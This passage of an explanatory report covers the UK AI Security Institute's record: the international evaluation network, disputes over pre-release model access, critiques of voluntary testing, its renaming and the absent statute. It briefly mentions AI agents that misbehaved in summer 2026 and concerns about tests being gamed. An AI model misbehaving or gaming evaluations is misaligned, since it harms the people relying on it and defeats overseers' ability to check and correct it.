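Leaders at Seoul also agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, a week after the review. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Beaumont wrote that the UK had helped to launch the network, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) names the US body CAISI as the founder.

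In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. British ministers presented the network as a way to build public trust so that more people would adopt AI. NIST said the US was taking part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

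The members have agreed on how to test models. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight points. For instance, testers should decide in advance what they want to find out and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They should also say how uncertain their results are and consider testing in several languages. The advice is sensible, but evaluators have not always followed it. Nobody outside the institute could have repeated its tests of May 2024, because it did not name the models.

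In July 2026 the network followed this with its first detailed guidance, on tests that software marks automatically. New outside testers will probably start with tests of this kind, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers choosing tests, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping records. The members plan to turn to AI agents next.

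Neither the eight points nor the main subjects of the guidance include a capability threshold. As far as the network's published work shows, governments have not agreed the thresholds that Ilott and Leung said were in preparation. In February 2026 the members were still discussing whether evaluators should use a "risk model", a theory of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real harm. Without a risk model, it is hard to decide how much of an ability is too much. The change in Washington probably also makes agreement less likely, because a shared limit on what models may do could easily count as the kind of foreign regulation that CAISI now has a duty to oppose.

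## How did outsiders judge its record, and what changed with the new name?

The institute could test a model before release only if the developer agreed, and the earliest serious criticism of its record was that most developers had not agreed.

### The dispute over early access

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had shared its models. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised the report in its newsletter and noted that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American regulations. Others at the companies worried that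 testing might leak trade secrets or delay releases.

Whether the companies broke a promise depends on what they had agreed to. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He wanted the institute to be ready to assess the next generation of models before companies deployed them in 2024. But commenters on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter could find no published text with specific commitments. One concluded that the companies had probably violated the spirit of an informal agreement but not a concrete written promise. This commenter also pointed out that the companies, when asked, had not denied that there was an agreement.

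The House of Commons science committee was more critical, saying in May 2024 that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models, contrary to the summit agreement. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

The institute's own statements did little to settle the matter. Hogarth's February announcement that pre-deployment testing had begun fits Politico's account, since the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra early. The May results also fit, since they covered only public models. Anthropic and OpenAI later gave early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Politico had therefore described a real failure, which two of the three companies had at least partly corrected by the end of the year. However, TIME could confirm early tests of only three of the review's 16 models, none of them Meta's.

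A group of 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI published the letter. Google had released the model in March without details of its safety testing, and the company said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release.

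Some people who work on AI safety thought the letter had the wrong target. They argued that most of the risk arises when companies use new models internally, before the public sees them. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) gives this argument some support, warning of risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A test shortly before release would come too late to catch those risks, however good the institute's access.

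The most serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Trump administration dropped its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

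The 2026 interruption lasted only 17 days, but it showed that a foreign government could stop even willing companies from cooperating with the institute simply by asking. The 2024 dispute, in which the institute had to persuade reluctant companies, had not exposed this weakness.

### The case against voluntary testing

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation studying how data and AI affect society, questioned whether better access would be enough. Its *Safety first?* (2024) appeared a few days before the Seoul summit and drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on AI evaluations. It concluded that the government's approach was failing to provide "appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe".

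Part of the case was that developers can game a test by training a model on the questions or by choosing the tests that suit the model best. The institute had some protection against this because it chose its own tests and kept many of the questions secret.

The Ada Lovelace researchers also complained that existing methods favour some risks over others and are particularly bad at detecting harm to minority groups. Secrecy does not address this complaint. The institute had deliberately focused on what Ilott and Leung called "the gravest of risks", so this is more a disagreement about priorities than a flaw in its tests.

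The model a company submits for testing may also differ from the one it sells. Small changes can alter a model's behaviour or override its safety features, and the researchers feared a "bait-and-switch" in which tests of one version are a poor guide to the version that billions of people use. The institute's later experience with two versions of Claude Mythos Preview supports this concern.

The researchers' most basic objection was that safety depends on how people use a system. Engineers who test an aircraft engine have a good idea of where it will operate, but a general-purpose model can go into almost any product, so testing GPT-4 reveals little about an app built on it. This argument is strong for everyday harms, such as a medical chatbot giving bad advice, but weaker for the dangers the institute mainly studies. If a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, that ability matters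 in almost any app that lets the user reach it.

The institute could not block a release or attach conditions to it. The researchers compared this to letting drug companies set the standards for their own products while regulators have no power to refuse approval. They wanted new laws that would let the institute and other regulators demand access to models and training data, and keep dangerous products off the market. They estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that the industry might have to pay.

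The disclaimers from Ilott and Leung and from Geoffrey Irving show that the institute had never claimed to provide the assurance its critics wanted. The institute and its critics largely agreed about what the tests could show. The disclaimers are good evidence against any charge that the institute misled the public, but they don't address the complaint that the public needed more than the institute offered.

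The critics' remedy has a problem too, because if evaluations are as unreliable as they argued, a regulator who used them to block models would often be guessing. The Ada Lovelace researchers replied, in effect, that the power to refuse approval improves testing, because companies then have to meet the regulator's standards. That is plausible, given the history of medicines. But their claim that testing is "only meaningful" with such powers goes too far, since a government that cannot stop a release can still use a warning to prepare for it.

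"We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". An evaluator that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. The institute did not always give in to that pressure, since it co-published the unflattering results on Claude's safeguards.

### Did the tests make models safer?

In January 2025, TIME credited the institute with "world-class AI safety testing" and with winning the industry's respect remarkably quickly, but found that it had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI systems safer. The institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings. TIME also doubted that ministers would push the companies hard, because Britain had little jurisdiction over most of them and wanted their investment.

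People inside the institute saw its value differently. Leung told TIME that only governments could legitimately make certain decisions about AI, and her colleagues argued that governments needed their own experts to have any influence over those decisions. By that standard, the institute could succeed even if its work didn't change any models.

Later verdicts were often kinder. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) called the institute the only well-resourced one of its kind, but also described a sharp turn in British policy. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judged the institute "highly effective", citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it had found in models before release, the spread of its software, and its success in recruiting people who could earn more elsewhere.

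The vulnerabilities are the best available reply to TIME, because a developer that learns of a flaw before release can fix it. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri did not say how many the companies had fixed. The institute's testing may well have contributed to the improvement in safeguards since 2024, but companies had their own reasons to strengthen them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought the institute should now depend less on early access. They suggested that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers and do more research on verification, which means checking claims about how developers built and tested their systems. They also warned it against becoming a research funder, though it had already launched three grant programmes.

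Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but saw it "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

There is better evidence that the institute has influenced the government. In September 2026 the AI minister used the institute's estimate of how quickly models' hacking abilities were growing to explain the danger to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He also listed the institute among the organisations whose AI agents had misbehaved that summer.

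On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter he had just received from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027.

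Ilott and Leung had written that evaluations would give governments a basis to decide "if, when and how to intervene". A prime minister quoted the institute's directors to MPs while calling for international action, which is good evidence that the institute was providing that basis.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The AI Action Summit in Paris had ended only days earlier, and its title had also lost the word "safety" that the Bletchley summit had used. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced several other changes:

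- A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crimes involving AI, including the production of child sexual abuse images.
- The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.
- It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".
- A separate government unit had agreed to work with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research.

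Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he argued in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Other parts of his department would deal with bias. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He also said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

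Kyle also presented the change as good for the economy. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but could not enjoy the benefits of AI without reducing its risks.

Reactions to the announcement were divided. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* took it as a hint that Britain, like the US, would pursue innovation without much regulation. It also wrongly reported that the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI". Kyle's statement to Parliament specifically included the possibility of danger from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

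Raywood, writing for the security trade press, was more positive and saw a chance for government departments to develop a shared understanding of the subject. Hogarth defended the new name, saying the institute had focused on security "from the start".

In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed the prospect of research into the dangers of using frontier models for defence. But she feared that superficial checks made in the name of security would lead to their approval before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. Her worry about industry was understandable, because the government had announced its agreement with Anthropic alongside the new name, although a different unit made the agreement.

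The institute's research areas show more clearly how far its work changed. The table compares Ilott and Leung's list of areas with a ministerial answer, *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), and with the institute's later publications.

| Area | The review, November 2024 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Listed | Listed by Lloyd |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Listed | Listed by Lloyd |
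| Autonomous AI | Listed | Listed by Lloyd |
| Safeguards | Listed | Not in Lloyd's answer, but testing continued |
| Effects on society | Listed | Not in Lloyd's answer, but research on persuasion continued |
| Criminal misuse | Not listed | Listed by Lloyd |
| Bias and free speech | Not listed | Explicitly excluded |

Kyle was mostly right that the work would stay the same. All five of the review's areas continued in some form, and the subject the government had ruled out was not on the review's list. The emphasis of the research on society did narrow. The AI Security Institute now publishes some of it under the heading "human influence", including a 2026 test of whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked. It has also studied how chatbots persuade people.

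Still, the exclusion of bias mattered somewhat. Sunak had included it among the social harms that governments discussed at Bletchley, and the Ada Lovelace researchers had wanted more attention to such harms, which they could no longer expect from the institute after February 2025.

### The promised law

Ilott and Leung called the plan for a statutory footing "a critical step" towards the power and independence the institute needed. An Act could protect the institute from a minister who wanted to close it, but the institute would need additional powers to make companies cooperate, including a right to see their models.

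Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In March 2025 ministers still had an "ambition" to legislate, according to Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*. By July they were more evasive. When asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use".

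Under regulation at the point of use, a medical regulator, for example, deals with AI in medicine. This partly meets the Ada Lovelace researchers' demand for attention to context, but it gives nobody a right to examine a general-purpose model before its release. The lack of that right is the institute's main difficulty.

In a Commons debate in December 2025, one speaker called the government's decision not to introduce an AI bill that session "profoundly disappointing" and asked for a stronger statutory remit for the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). In June 2026, members of the House of Lords were still proposing ways to prepare an AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In November, human rights and technology groups wrote to Burnham asking for one that included an independent regulator.

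As of early December 2026, no bill to put the institute on a statutory footing has followed. The closest is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Cabinet Office said in October that it would consider using the bill and related rules to protect essential services from AI risks and improve the reporting of serious incidents. The Cabinet Office did not propose giving the institute a legal right to test models.

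Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised the same day to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The institute, by contrast, has the experts but no law to enforce, and it wrote that October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

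A law might not have prevented the interruption of September 2026. The Ada Lovelace researchers had suggested making access a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. An American company facing that condition and a conflicting request from the White House could still have delayed its British launch.
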